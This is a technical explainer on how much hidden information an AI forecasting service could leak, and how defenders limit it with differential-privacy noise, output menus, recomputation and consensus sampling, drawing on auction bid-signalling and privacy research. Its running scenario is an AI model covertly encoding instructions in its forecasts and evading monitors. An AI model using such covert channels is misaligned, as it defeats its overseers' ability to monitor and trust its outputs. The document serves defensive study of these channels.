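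The newer bound is still looser than necessary. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, prove a limit of ε²/8 nats, or 0.18 × ε² bits, for each secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their exact formula gives the amount that randomised response reveals, which is 0.16 bits at epsilon 1 and 0.0018 bits at epsilon 0.1. The newer bound uses the distance between two opposite messages, but what a receiver learns depends on each message's distance from their average, which is half as large. Halving the distance cuts the information to a quarter. The same saving applies when the whole message is the protected item. Any one output multiplies the receiver's probabilities for different messages by factors whose ratio is at most e^ε, and Hoeffding's lemma then gives ε²/8.

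*Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that researchers have disagreed about the exact relation between differential privacy and mutual information. Cuff and Yu restate the privacy guarantee as a limit on what the output reveals about one entry to someone who already knows all the others, whatever the distribution of the data. They note that their formula resembles Shannon's formula for capacity. The two formulas are the same when the message is the only entry, because there are no others to know.

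### What the noise does to the forecasts

To limit a million forecasts to 1,000 bits in total, 0.72 × ε² has to be 0.001, so ε is about 0.037 for each forecast. To limit them to a single bit, ε has to be about 0.0012.

| Epsilon per forecast | Most bits in a day (ε²/2) | Most bits in a day (ε²/8) | Standard deviation of the noise | Added Brier penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720,000 | 180,000 | 2.8 points | 0.0008 |
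| 0.1 | 7,200 | 1,800 | 28 points | 0.041 |
| 0.037 | 1,000 | 250 | 76 points | 0.073 |
| 0.0012 | 1 | 0.25 | 2,400 points | 0.083 |

The last column assumes that the honest predictions are calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They would score 0.167 on average, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, so the value of the forecasts is the difference, 0.083. The column also assumes that customers correct for the noise as well as they can by moving the noisy numbers towards 50%. At epsilon 0.1, for example, the noise varies about as much as the honest predictions do, so the best simple correction is to halve each noisy forecast's distance from 50%. This keeps about half the value of the forecasts. The correction doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only uses numbers that are already public.

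At epsilon 1 the forecasts lose hardly any accuracy, but the limit is far too high to stop a 1,000-bit instruction. At epsilon 0.037 they lose about seven-eighths of their value. The tighter bound lets the defender double epsilon to 0.074 and still stay within 1,000 bits. This reduces the noise to 38 points and the penalty to 0.053, so the forecasts keep a little over a third of their value.

Gaussian noise meets the same limit with less noise than the Laplace mechanism, 27 points by Shannon's formula. The resulting loss is 0.039 with the correction, compared with 0.07 for customers who take the noisy numbers at face value. The Laplace mechanism's extra noise limits what every single output can reveal, not just the average.

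A service that published only "likely" or "unlikely" could use randomised response instead. At epsilon 0.037, it would publish the model's answer 50.9% of the time and the opposite 49.1% of the time.

The defender can also test whether the noise works. Steinke and colleagues toss a coin for each of many planted examples to decide whether a model trains on it, then guess which examples the model saw. If the training is ε-differentially private, these guesses cannot be right more than e^ε/(e^ε + 1) of the time on average. If 75 out of 100 are right, ε is at least 0.70 with 95% confidence. A defender could plant random shifts in the forecasts and try to recover them from the published numbers. Such a test can expose faulty noise, but it can't prove that the noise is sufficient. For an image model trained with a theoretical ε of 8, their test could show only that ε was at least 3.5.

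### The limit on the size of a shift

All the figures in the table depend on the sender keeping its shifts within 1 point, which the noise does not enforce. If the sender moved some forecasts up or down by 10 points, epsilon would be ten times as large for those forecasts, and each could carry up to a hundred times as much information. Only the loss of accuracy would discourage such large shifts, and a defender without the honest predictions can't check individual forecasts for them.

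Without the assumption, the defender would have to set the sensitivity at 100 points for the guarantee to cover any number the model might output. At epsilon 0.037, the noise would then have a standard deviation of 3,800 points.

Better-designed noise cannot solve this problem, because a guarantee that covers every possible output also covers the honest prediction. If a published number can reveal at most 0.001 bits about any information the model has, it can reveal at most 0.001 bits about whether the parcel will be late. A calibrated forecast of 63% gives about 0.05 bits about the outcome to someone who would otherwise have assumed 50%, so the defender would be blocking the forecast along with the message. Bun and Steinke find the same drawback in databases, where a strong enough guarantee also hides the facts about the whole population that the analyst wanted.

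Differential privacy can therefore separate a message from a forecast only if something else keeps the message's effect small.

### Composition

The simplest composition rule adds up the epsilons. A hundred outputs with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 10, and a million outputs with an epsilon of 0.0012 each have a total of about 1,200. That total allows a factor of e^1200, which is no guarantee, even though the same million outputs reveal at most 1 bit on average.

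The two results are compatible because the sum is the total loss when every output has the largest possible loss in the same direction, and the chance of that is negligible. Bun and Steinke show that the total loss exceeds ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ, where ρ is the sum of the ε²/2 terms. For the million forecasts limited to 1 bit, ρ is 0.69, and the total loss has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 6.9.

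Whichever rule the defender uses, the total grows with every output, so researchers speak of a privacy budget that the outputs use up. If the service has a lifetime budget of 1,000 bits and an epsilon of 0.1 per forecast, the ε²/2 bound allows it to issue 139,000 forecasts, and it would have to stop after 3 hours and 20 minutes.

If the defender instead renews the budget every morning, the long-run total has no limit. Even with a limit of 1 bit a day, ten days would be enough in principle to send a choice among 1,024 agreed instructions, and less than three years would be enough to send the full 1,000 bits. To keep a whole year's forecasts within 1,000 bits, the defender would have to reduce epsilon from 0.037 to 0.0019 and use 19 times as much noise.

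### Apple's daily budgets

Apple made this choice when it began collecting usage data with differential privacy in 2016. Its devices add noise to each item, such as an emoji the user has typed, before sending it to Apple. Apple did not publish its epsilons, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the software.

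Each item had an epsilon of 1 or 2, in line with the research literature. But a device could send several items a day: one emoji and one search item at epsilon 1, two new words at epsilon 2, and ten links into apps at epsilon 1, for a total of 16 a day. Apple renewed the budget daily and carried over any unused amount, so a user who typed no emoji for 20 days could use up the saved budget in two days. The total for a device could therefore reach 16 times the number of days since its owner had opted in, with no upper limit.

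In practice the daily totals were lower. Tang and colleagues put them at 6 on Macs and 14 on iPhones. Macs did not seem to have the feature that reported links into apps yet, and the iPhones had older settings that allowed one new word a day instead of two. In a test version of the next iPhone software, the daily total had risen by at least 29. An epsilon of 14 allows the odds of a suspicion to rise 1.2 million-fold, so one day's data could in theory turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into a better than even chance. According to 9to5Mac, McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called 14 a day "relatively pointless" as a safeguard. AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says* puts the lifetime ceiling of Google's system for the Chrome browser at 8 or 9, and adds that Apple disagreed with many of the study's points.

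Apple has a reasonable defence. In its *Differential Privacy Overview*, Apple accepts that many observations of one user could in theory reveal that user's activity, and says this is why it limits contributions. In *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (December 2017), it explained that the reports carry no device identifiers and that the server discards internet addresses and any link between records. One person's reports are much harder to combine if nobody can tell which ones belong together. With linked reports, the noise would soon average out. If a device reported a yes-or-no fact once a day at epsilon 1, the majority answer after 31 days would be right more than 99% of the time.

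A forecasting service can't unlink its outputs in the same way, because it has to identify which parcel or pump each forecast is about. The receiver can therefore put the forecasts in order and decode them together.

Daily budgets are still common. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* gives epsilons between 2 and 16 per user per day for Apple's features, which add up to 54, although he expects that a calculation including the removal of identifiers would give a stronger guarantee. Google's reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic used 2.64 per user per day. LinkedIn caps each analyst who queries one of its systems at 34.9 per month. Some releases have a fixed total instead, such as Microsoft's one-off dataset on US broadband coverage, with an epsilon of 0.2 per user. Companies now publish their epsilons more often than in 2017, and in 2026 researchers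 at Harvard launched a public registry of them.

### What ordinary deployments protect

An epsilon means little unless you know what it protects. In Desfontaines's list, the protected item can be everything about one person, one person's activity on one day, a single trip, or a single word typed on a phone. None of these is a message that runs through all the outputs.

The 2020 US census shows how much the limit for one person can differ from the limit for a whole database. For the data used to draw voting districts, ρ was 2.63 per person, which limits what the tables reveal about any one person to 3.8 bits on average. Bun and Steinke show that, if people's records are independent, the limit for a whole database is the limit for one person multiplied by the number of people. For 331 million residents, that is about 1.3 billion bits. Such a high limit is acceptable because a census is supposed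 to reveal a great deal about the population.

If the records are related, the limit can be much higher. Cuff and Yu point out that the guarantee limits what an observer can learn about one record when they already know all the others. It doesn't limit what someone who knows less can learn from records that resemble each other. The shifts that carry a hidden message are an extreme case, because they all depend on the same secret.

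Ordinary differential privacy also assumes that the program computing the answers is trustworthy, and protects only against the people who read them. A forecasting service could truthfully promise an epsilon of 0.1 for each customer's record while its own model was hiding a message in the forecasts. Changing one customer's record would barely affect the forecasts, but changing the message would alter all of them. Any noise the company added afterwards would still interfere with the message, but the promised epsilon could not be used to calculate how much.

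### Stricter measures of leakage

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if a system occasionally leaks a whole message. Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely instructions is chosen each day, which takes 10 bits to specify. A system that reveals the instruction in full on one day in ten, and nothing on the other days, leaks an average of 1 bit a day. But the receiver's chance of guessing the instruction on a given day rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 10.

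Min-entropy leakage measures this directly. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the output improves the receiver's chance of guessing the secret in one try. In this example, it is 6.7 bits. For randomised response at epsilon 1, the chance of guessing the secret bit rises from 50% to 73%, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.55 bits, compared with 0.16 bits of mutual information.

Alvim and colleagues prove that differential privacy also limits min-entropy leakage. If a long message is the only protected item, their bound is about 1.44 × ε bits, where ε is the total for all outputs. This bound is proportional to ε rather than ε², so it is much weaker than the average limit when ε is small. To guarantee under this bound that a day's forecasts at most double the receiver's chance of guessing the message, the defender would need an ε of 0.0000007 per forecast and about 1,700 times as much noise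 as it takes to limit average leakage to 1 bit.

Maximal leakage is stricter still. It covers guesses about any part or feature of the secret, such as only the first word of an instruction, and takes the worst case over all of them. The formula is

log₂ Σ max Pr(y | x),

where the maximum is over all possible secrets x and the sum runs over all outputs y. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, consider observers who value a correct guess in different ways. They prove that maximal leakage is an upper limit for all of them, as long as the value is never negative. A defender who fears a short instruction that would do damage even if it got through only once has good reason to use one of these stricter measures, although the noise they call for would leave nothing of the forecasts.

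## Signalling through public figures and averages

An ordinary privacy guarantee limits how much one contributor can affect a published figure. A group acting together can affect it far more. People have long used public numbers to coordinate. In one well-documented case, companies in a government auction warned each other through the last digits of their bids.

### Market numbers in auction bids

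The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it offered 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 local markets, known as the D, E and F blocks. Companies bid in rounds on all the licences at once. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the name of the bidder. Companies entered their bids to the dollar. Many bids were in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so the last three digits hardly affected the price, and some companies used those digits to identify a market.

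*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how two companies, USWest and McLeod, competed for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest warned McLeod off Rochester by putting that number in the last three digits of a $313,378 bid for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder for 35 rounds. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest repeated the warning with a bid of $62,378 in Marshalltown, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

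Naming one of 493 markets takes about 9 bits, and writing the number into a bid changed the price by less than $1,000. The companies used the FCC's market numbers as their code, so they did not have to agree on one beforehand, but the FCC and everyone else could also read the messages.

Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the US Department of Justice on the bidding, searched all 23,157 bids for cases in which one company punished another for competing with it. They confirmed 37, of which 23 involved market numbers. The punishing company soon won the licence it wanted in 12 of those 23 cases and in 7 of the other 14, so the digits seem to have made little difference. Many suspicious-looking digits had innocent explanations. 1,551 bids ended in 1, probably because bidders hoped to beat a rival by a dollar, and a company called NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a signature.

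Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won 476 licences, which covered about 40% of the available spectrum by population. On the D and E blocks they paid $2.52 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for the other bidders. Part of this gap came from one company, Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, the signalling bidders paid $3.06 and the others $4.41, a 31% discount for those who signalled. On the F block, where competition was stronger, the adjusted prices were $1.23 for signalling bidders and $1.47 for the others.

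These differences do not prove that signalling lowered the prices, because the six companies may have had other advantages. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial. They estimate that the government lost only $12 million to $18 million, out of more than $2 billion, on the licences that companies won directly by signalling. They suspect that the indirect losses were larger, because the threat of retaliation could keep a rival out of a market without any signal.

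In November 1998 the U.S. Department of Justice sued three bidders, Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding. It alleged that they had used coded bids to reach agreements with other bidders, and that these agreements had reduced what the government received for licences in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock. The companies settled without admitting or denying guilt (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases*, 1998). Mercury had told the FCC that the digits in its bids were "nothing more than gamesmanship" (RCR Wireless, *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*).

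### A fixed menu of bids

To stop the signalling, the FCC made companies choose their bids from a short menu, typically of nine amounts, instead of typing them in. The lowest was the minimum acceptable bid, and the others were about 10%, 20% and so on above it. A choice among nine amounts can carry at most 3.2 bits, and choosing anything other than the minimum raises the bid by at least about 10%.

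*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares four auctions held between 1995 and 2008. In the first, where companies could type in any amount, 48.7% of bids were above the minimum. In the auctions of 2000 and 2006, which used the nine-amount menu, this share was between 1% and 1.5%. A company that wanted its bids to look normal in those auctions could convey less than 0.2 bits through each amount. The share fell to 0.03% in 2008, but most licences in that auction had only one acceptable bid per round.

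Even with the menu, companies could still signal by their choice of licence. In 2006 T-Mobile had been the highest bidder for Hawaii for about 60 rounds when Cavalier Wireless outbid it. T-Mobile responded by bidding again for Hawaii and also for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had long been the highest bidder and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier took back Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again.

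In the 2008 auction the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the end. Bajari and Yeo found 67 apparent cases of retaliation, compared with 103 in the 2006 auction. By their strictest test, there were 17 in 2008 and 38 in 2006. The fall per bid is steeper, because companies made more than twice as many bids in 2008. But the two auctions differed in other ways, and Bajari and Yeo stress that their counts do not prove collusion. Some of the 67 cases were probably coincidences, since the companies could not see who had outbid them, and some of the 103 probably were too.

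According to Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (2009), the auction's designers did not expect trouble from the last three digits of bids because honest bidders had no use for them. Marshall and Marx recommend that designers consider revealing less about who is bidding and how the auction is going. Restricting bidders to a menu of bids corresponds to rounding a service's forecasts. A service that can choose which forecasts to issue, or when, can still signal, as T-Mobile did.

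### Averages preserve a shared shift

A public aggregate, such as an average or an index, combines many contributions into one number. Averaging cancels most independent noise, but it doesn't reduce a shift that all the contributions share.

Suppose a service publishes the average of 10,000 forecasts, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 5/√10,000 = 0.05 points. If the sender raises every forecast by 0.2 points, the average also rises by 0.2 points, which is four times that standard deviation.

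The receiver still has to know roughly what the honest average would be. If honest predictions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average of 10,000 of them varies by about 0.29 points from one batch to the next, which is enough to hide a shift of 0.2 points. As with individual forecasts, a sender who knows the honest averages in advance can overcome this variation with a suitable code.

The table applies Shannon's formula to shifts of 1 point and noise of 5 points.

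| What the service publishes | Where the defender adds noise | Hidden bits per 10,000 forecasts | Forecasts needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast | To each forecast | 283 | 35,000 |
| One average per 10,000 forecasts | To each forecast before averaging | 4.3 | 2.3 million |
| One average per 10,000 forecasts | To the average | 0.028 | 350 million |

Publishing only averages cuts the amount of hidden information that can be sent by more than 98%. Each average carries far more than a single forecast, but there are far fewer averages. Adding the noise after averaging cuts the amount much further, and sending the instruction in the running example would then take almost a year. But an average with 5 points of noise is no more precise than a single noisy forecast, and people usually want averages for their precision. Averages also don't help a customer who wants to know about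 one particular parcel.

### Group privacy

Differential privacy gives a group of contributors a weaker guarantee, known as group privacy, than it gives each one alone. Changing one contributor's data can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε, so changing the data of k contributors can multiply it by up to e^(kε), which gives the group an epsilon of kε.

Suppose 10,000 contributors each submit a forecast between 0 and 100%, and a defender publishes the average with enough Laplace noise to hide any one contributor's forecast at epsilon 1. One contributor can move the average by at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 points, so the noise scale is also 0.01 points. If all 10,000 contributors raise their forecasts by 1 point, the average rises by 1 point, which is 100 times the noise scale. The epsilon for this joint shift is 100, so the shift can change the probability of a published result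 by a factor of up to e^100, which is far too large to hide it.

The same noise would hide a small group fairly well. A hundred contributors who each add 1 point move the average by 0.01 points, as much as one contributor would by changing a forecast from 0 to 100%. The defender would need 100 times as much noise to hide a 1-point shift by all 10,000 contributors at epsilon 1. A company that runs one model to produce all 10,000 forecasts should calculate the guarantee for the whole group, because a single sender could shift them all.

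### When contributors add their own noise

In local differential privacy, people's own devices add noise to their data before sending it, as Apple devices do. The organisation collecting the reports never sees the true data, but it also can't check that the devices really add the noise. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that a small coordinated group can exploit this to gain more influence than it would have without any noise.

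Suppose a million people answer a yes-or-no question using randomised response at epsilon 0.1, so each report matches the true answer 52.5% of the time. If everyone's true answer changed from "no" to "yes", the share of "yes" reports would rise only from 47.5% to 52.5%. To estimate the true share, the collector has to stretch this 5-point range to 100 points, which multiplies each report's effect on the estimate by about 20.

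Suppose that 10,000 people whose true answer is "no" skip the randomisation and all report "yes". They make up 1% of the total, but they raise the estimate by about 10.5 points. If they had lied but still randomised their answers as instructed, they would have raised it by 1 point. The noise from the honest reports has a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so it would not hide the 10.5-point rise.

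In general, m coordinated people out of n can move such an estimate by about m/(εn) instead of m/n. Their effect exceeds the ordinary noise once m is above about √n, or 1,000 people in this example. Cheu and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every reasonably accurate method that meets the same privacy guarantee and has people send their reports without further exchanges.

The problem is worse for questions with many possible answers, such as which word someone typed. With d possible answers, a group of m users out of n can distort the results by about m√d/(εn). For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and ε = 1, roughly 1% of users could make the results meaningless. Some popular methods are more vulnerable than they need to be. In the simplest version, each person sends a separate noisy bit for every word, which gives the group about √d times more influence than the best methods allow.

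Cheu and colleagues considered attackers who want to spoil the statistics, but a group could also use this influence to send a signal through them. The remedies the researchers suggest include checking that devices run the correct software and using cryptography to add the noise jointly. Collectors can also look for suspicious reports, although *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) warns that they can't always identify fake users who adapt to avoid detection. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) mentions another approach, which requires users to prove cryptographically that they followed the rules.

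### Private prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price is a public forecast. Companies including Google and Hewlett-Packard have run such markets for their staff. Employees may hesitate to bet against their own team if colleagues could find out. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, studied whether noise could hide what each person believes.

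For one-off bets, each person states a probability and a stake, and the organiser can randomise the payments so that people still do best on average by reporting honestly. With many bettors and similar stakes, the randomness in each person's payment becomes small.

Continuous trading is harder to protect. In many of these markets, a program called an automated market maker sets the price from the sum of all past trades, so anyone who watches the price can work out the exact size of each trade. Noise in the price would hide the trades, but each random change could also create a bargain. If noise lowers the price from 60 to 55 cents, a trader who believes the right price is 60 cents can buy at an expected profit of 5 cents a share, at the market maker's expense.

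Cummings and colleagues prove that to keep the market maker's losses below a fixed limit, e^ε must grow faster than linearly with the number of trades. Even if e^ε only equalled the number of trades, ε would reach 13.8 after a million trades, which is very weak protection.

The proof covers only markets of this type. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) avoids the problem by charging a small fee for each trade. Traders pay it before they see the next random change in the price, so the market maker can set the fee high enough to cover their average gain from the noise. People with useful information still find it worthwhile to trade. The market also grows in stages, and the fees from one stage help pay for the next, so the organiser's total subsidy stays limited however many people take part.

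Even this design protects only one trade of limited size. Someone who makes a hundred coordinated trades gets the weaker guarantee of group privacy, so their combined effect on the price may still be visible. Other traders can partly counteract such a signal, because they would profit from trading against a hidden shift just as they do from trading against noise, and their trades would push the price back. But the fee limits this correction, since with a 1-cent fee nobody gains by correcting a 1-point shift.

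### How noise can undo collusion

Noise is more effective against a group whose members would each gain by breaking their agreement. Suppose several companies agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each could earn more by secretly producing extra, so the agreement lasts only if the others can detect cheating and punish it. Folk theorems in game theory show that players who interact repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain a wide range of agreements by threatening punishment.

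Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, prove that noise can remove this possibility. In their model, players do not see each other's actions, only a noisy signal such as a market price. The signal is differentially private with respect to each player's action, apart from a small allowance γ in the probabilities. Payoffs in each round range from 0 to 1, and δ is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. In any equilibrium, the most that a player could gain in a single round by switching to a different action is

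η = δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

To see why, suppose a player could gain more than this by cheating. The others can react only to the signal, and cheating changes the signal's probabilities so little that the player's average future payoff falls by at most ε + γ per round. All future rounds together count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the current one, so the immediate gain would outweigh any punishment and the player would cheat.

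If ε + γ is 0.001 and δ is 0.9, η is 0.009. In every round, each player's payoff must be within 0.9% of the payoff range from the best they could get, given what the others are doing. Players can't sustain collusion that requires any of them to give up more than that in a round. But if δ is 0.999, η is 0.999, and the theorem rules out almost nothing. Players who interact many times a day may have a δ close to 1, because the next round is only minutes away.

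The theorem matters most for large groups. In one of Pai and colleagues' examples, n companies choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their average output and on random changes in demand. One company's effect on the average is proportional to 1/n, so the price provides less information about each company as n grows. With δ held fixed, large groups cannot sustain collusion in this market. The same reasoning rules out agreements that would benefit everyone, because those also depend on detecting cheats.

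This result is compatible with theorems that allow cooperation even when players observe each other imperfectly, because the classic folk theorems let the players become more and more patient, while Pai and colleagues keep patience fixed and let the group grow. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) reviews several theorems that allow such cooperation, some of which assume that the players can also communicate publicly.

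The spectrum auctions of the 1990s were far from meeting the conditions of the anti-folk theorem. Contests for a licence often involved only two companies, and the FCC published exactly what each had done. In 2008 the FCC hid the bidders' names, which made it harder to identify and punish a rival. The lower count of retaliation that year is consistent with the theorem.

The theorem does not rule out coordination between allies. If everyone in a group wants the message to get through, sending it is each member's best action in every round, so they need no threat of punishment. The theorem also limits only what the signal reveals about one player's change of action, while a message can depend on many players changing their actions together.

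Noise hinders enforcement among rivals much more than communication among allies. Suppose 10,000 rival forecasters agree to raise their forecasts by 1 point, and one secretly doesn't. This changes the average by 0.0001 points, or one five-hundredth of the noise. Even if the others knew all the honest averages, they would need more than two million published averages to detect the missing shift at three standard errors, and they still wouldn't know who was responsible. If the forecasters are allies and all make the shift, the average moves by 20 standard errors, and a receiver who knows the honest average can detect it at once. If one model produces all the forecasts, the enforcement problem doesn't arise.

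## Limits that do not rely on noise

A sender can convey information only by choosing among outputs. Noise makes these choices harder to read without removing any, but a defender can also restrict which outputs are allowed. If only one output is acceptable for each input, the capacity for hidden messages is zero and the forecasts lose no accuracy.

### Running the model again

When the service records the inputs to every forecast, a defender with a copy of the model can rerun it and compare the results. If the service issued 64% and the rerun gives 63%, something changed the forecast after the model produced it. The cause could be an intruder on the company's servers or a hidden routine in the program that formats the forecasts. A single mismatch is enough to reveal the change, whereas the statistical monitor described earlier needs thousands of forecasts to find a 1-point shift.

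Both runs must make the same random draws, so the defender has to supply the seed, the number that determines those draws. A sender that picked its own seed could keep trying seeds until the model gave the forecast the sender wanted.

The defender doesn't have to check everything. If the sender has altered a share p of the forecasts, k random checks find at least one alteration with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k,

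a formula that Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, applies to audits of AI companies. A sender can manage with very few alterations, because the choice of which forecasts to alter also carries information. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to pick 66 forecasts out of a million, so 66 shifts could in principle convey the whole 1,000-bit instruction to a receiver who knows the honest predictions. Even then, a defender who rechecks 45,000 forecasts, or 4.5% of the day's output, has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 66.

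### Why two honest runs can differ

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, but to 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input gave 80 different answers, even though the model always took its most likely token.

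Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens still matched when both runs used the same seed, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to limit hidden messages. In its scenario, an attacker controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights in the model's answers. If the defender would accept any of m tokens at some position, the attacker can convey at most log₂ m bits there. For a model with 30 billion weights, this left the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

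In their tests, rounding errors left more than one acceptable choice for about 2% of tokens. If 2% of forecasts had two acceptable values, a day's output could carry up to 20,000 bits, or twenty instructions. This is not much less than the 28,000 bits that get through 5 points of noise, but the forecasts stay accurate. A service that reads probabilities directly from the model can lower the limit further by rounding them. If two runs never differ by more than 0.001 points, they round to the same whole percent unless the forecast is within 0.001 points of a rounding boundary. That leaves two acceptable values for about 0.2% of forecasts, or 2,000 bits a day.

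Using different chips for the two runs makes small alterations harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from two types of chip, their standard test on the 30-billion-weight model missed a fault that, 1% of the time, picked at random between the two most likely tokens. A test that counted rare, large differences more heavily worked much better.

### Making the runs match exactly

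Cankaya shows that most of these differences are predictable. A second run matches the first in every bit if the company records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the server processed together at each step. The defender doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the results of four types of NVIDIA chip, including their rounding errors. The exceptions were a few routines, rarely used in modern software, that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The tests covered only NVIDIA chips and only running models, not training them.

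Other researchers keep the order of the additions fixed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, did this for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation, and got identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips. They also found that one model's standard prompt contained the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs. This alone changed the output for up to 37.6% of prompts. A defender therefore has to record everything the model receives, including text that the software adds.

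Some widely used software already has a mode that is meant to give repeatable results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two such programs in four configurations. Three of the four gave matching results in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. These tests compare every bit of the scores used to pick a token, so many of the mismatches would not change a forecast in whole percents.

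If an outside auditor has no access to the weights, a company can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the model correctly, but producing one takes far too long for a forecasting service. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that a single run of a model with 70 billion weights took 13.9 hours, including the time to prove a sample of 5 of the computation's 163 parts. At that speed, one machine could cover fewer than two forecasts a day. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights.

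### When the shift is in the weights

Recomputation does not expose a message that the model itself hides in its predictions. If the model's weights lead it to answer 64% where the honest prediction is 63%, the second run will also give 64%, and the two will match exactly. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme gives no protection when the leak is part of the model's intended behaviour. In the running example, the AI behind the service hides the message, so it can still send up to 1 bit per forecast.

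Exact recomputation restricts what the message can contain. The forecasts then depend only on the weights, the recorded inputs and the defender's seed, so the model cannot pass on anything else, such as data from another program on the same server. If the receiver is a copy of the model, it already has the weights, so the message can give it new information only about inputs it doesn't have. But a person or a different program could still receive an instruction stored in the weights.

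### Consensus sampling

A different model may not make the same hidden shifts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine k models when at least s of them are safe but nobody knows which. The defender also chooses a maximum number of rounds, R.

1. The program picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It calculates how likely each of the k models was to give that answer.
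3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. For one parcel, each safe model answers 62% a quarter of the time, 63% half the time and 64% a quarter of the time. The third model always answers 64% because it is sending a message.

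| Answer | Probability in each safe model | Probability in the third model | Chance of acceptance | Share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 20% |
| 63% | 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 40% |
| 64% | 0.25 | 1 | 50% | 40% |

The third model raises the share of 64% answers from 25% to 40%, compared with 100% if it were used alone. If it answered 70%, which neither safe model would give, the program would always reject that answer. Each round produces an accepted answer 62.5% of the time, so with five rounds the program abstains on 0.7% of forecasts, or about 7,400 a day.

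To bound how much unsafe models can convey, Kalai and colleagues compare the program with an imaginary one. The imaginary program first draws R answers from the safe models alone, where R is the number of rounds. The unsafe models can then influence only which of these answers it gives, or whether it abstains, so they have at most R + 1 options. Each answer has the same probability under both programs, so the same limit applies to the real one. An answer can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits of the unsafe models' message, which is 1 bit with one round and 2 bits with three.

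Consensus sampling strongly limits what can be hidden in an output that could otherwise hold a lot. Kalai and colleagues tested it on three sources of images, one of which hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every picture. The number takes 67 bits, and the receiver's program could read it from all 150 of that source's images. Consensus sampling let none of these images through in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of the trials with one round and in none with four. The test was easy because the source with the hidden numbers gave each of its own images a probability of 1 and the other sources' images a probability of zero.

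The limit is much less useful for forecasts, because the leakage can add up over repeated answers. The total over n forecasts can reach n × log₂(R + 1) bits. With one round, that is 1 bit per forecast, the same as the running example allows with no defence, and 1,000 forecasts could carry the instruction. The actual leak may be much smaller. If the third model in the example answers 62% to send a 0 and 64% to send a 1, each forecast conveys about 0.05 bits, and the instruction takes about 20,000 forecasts, which is still only half an hour of output.

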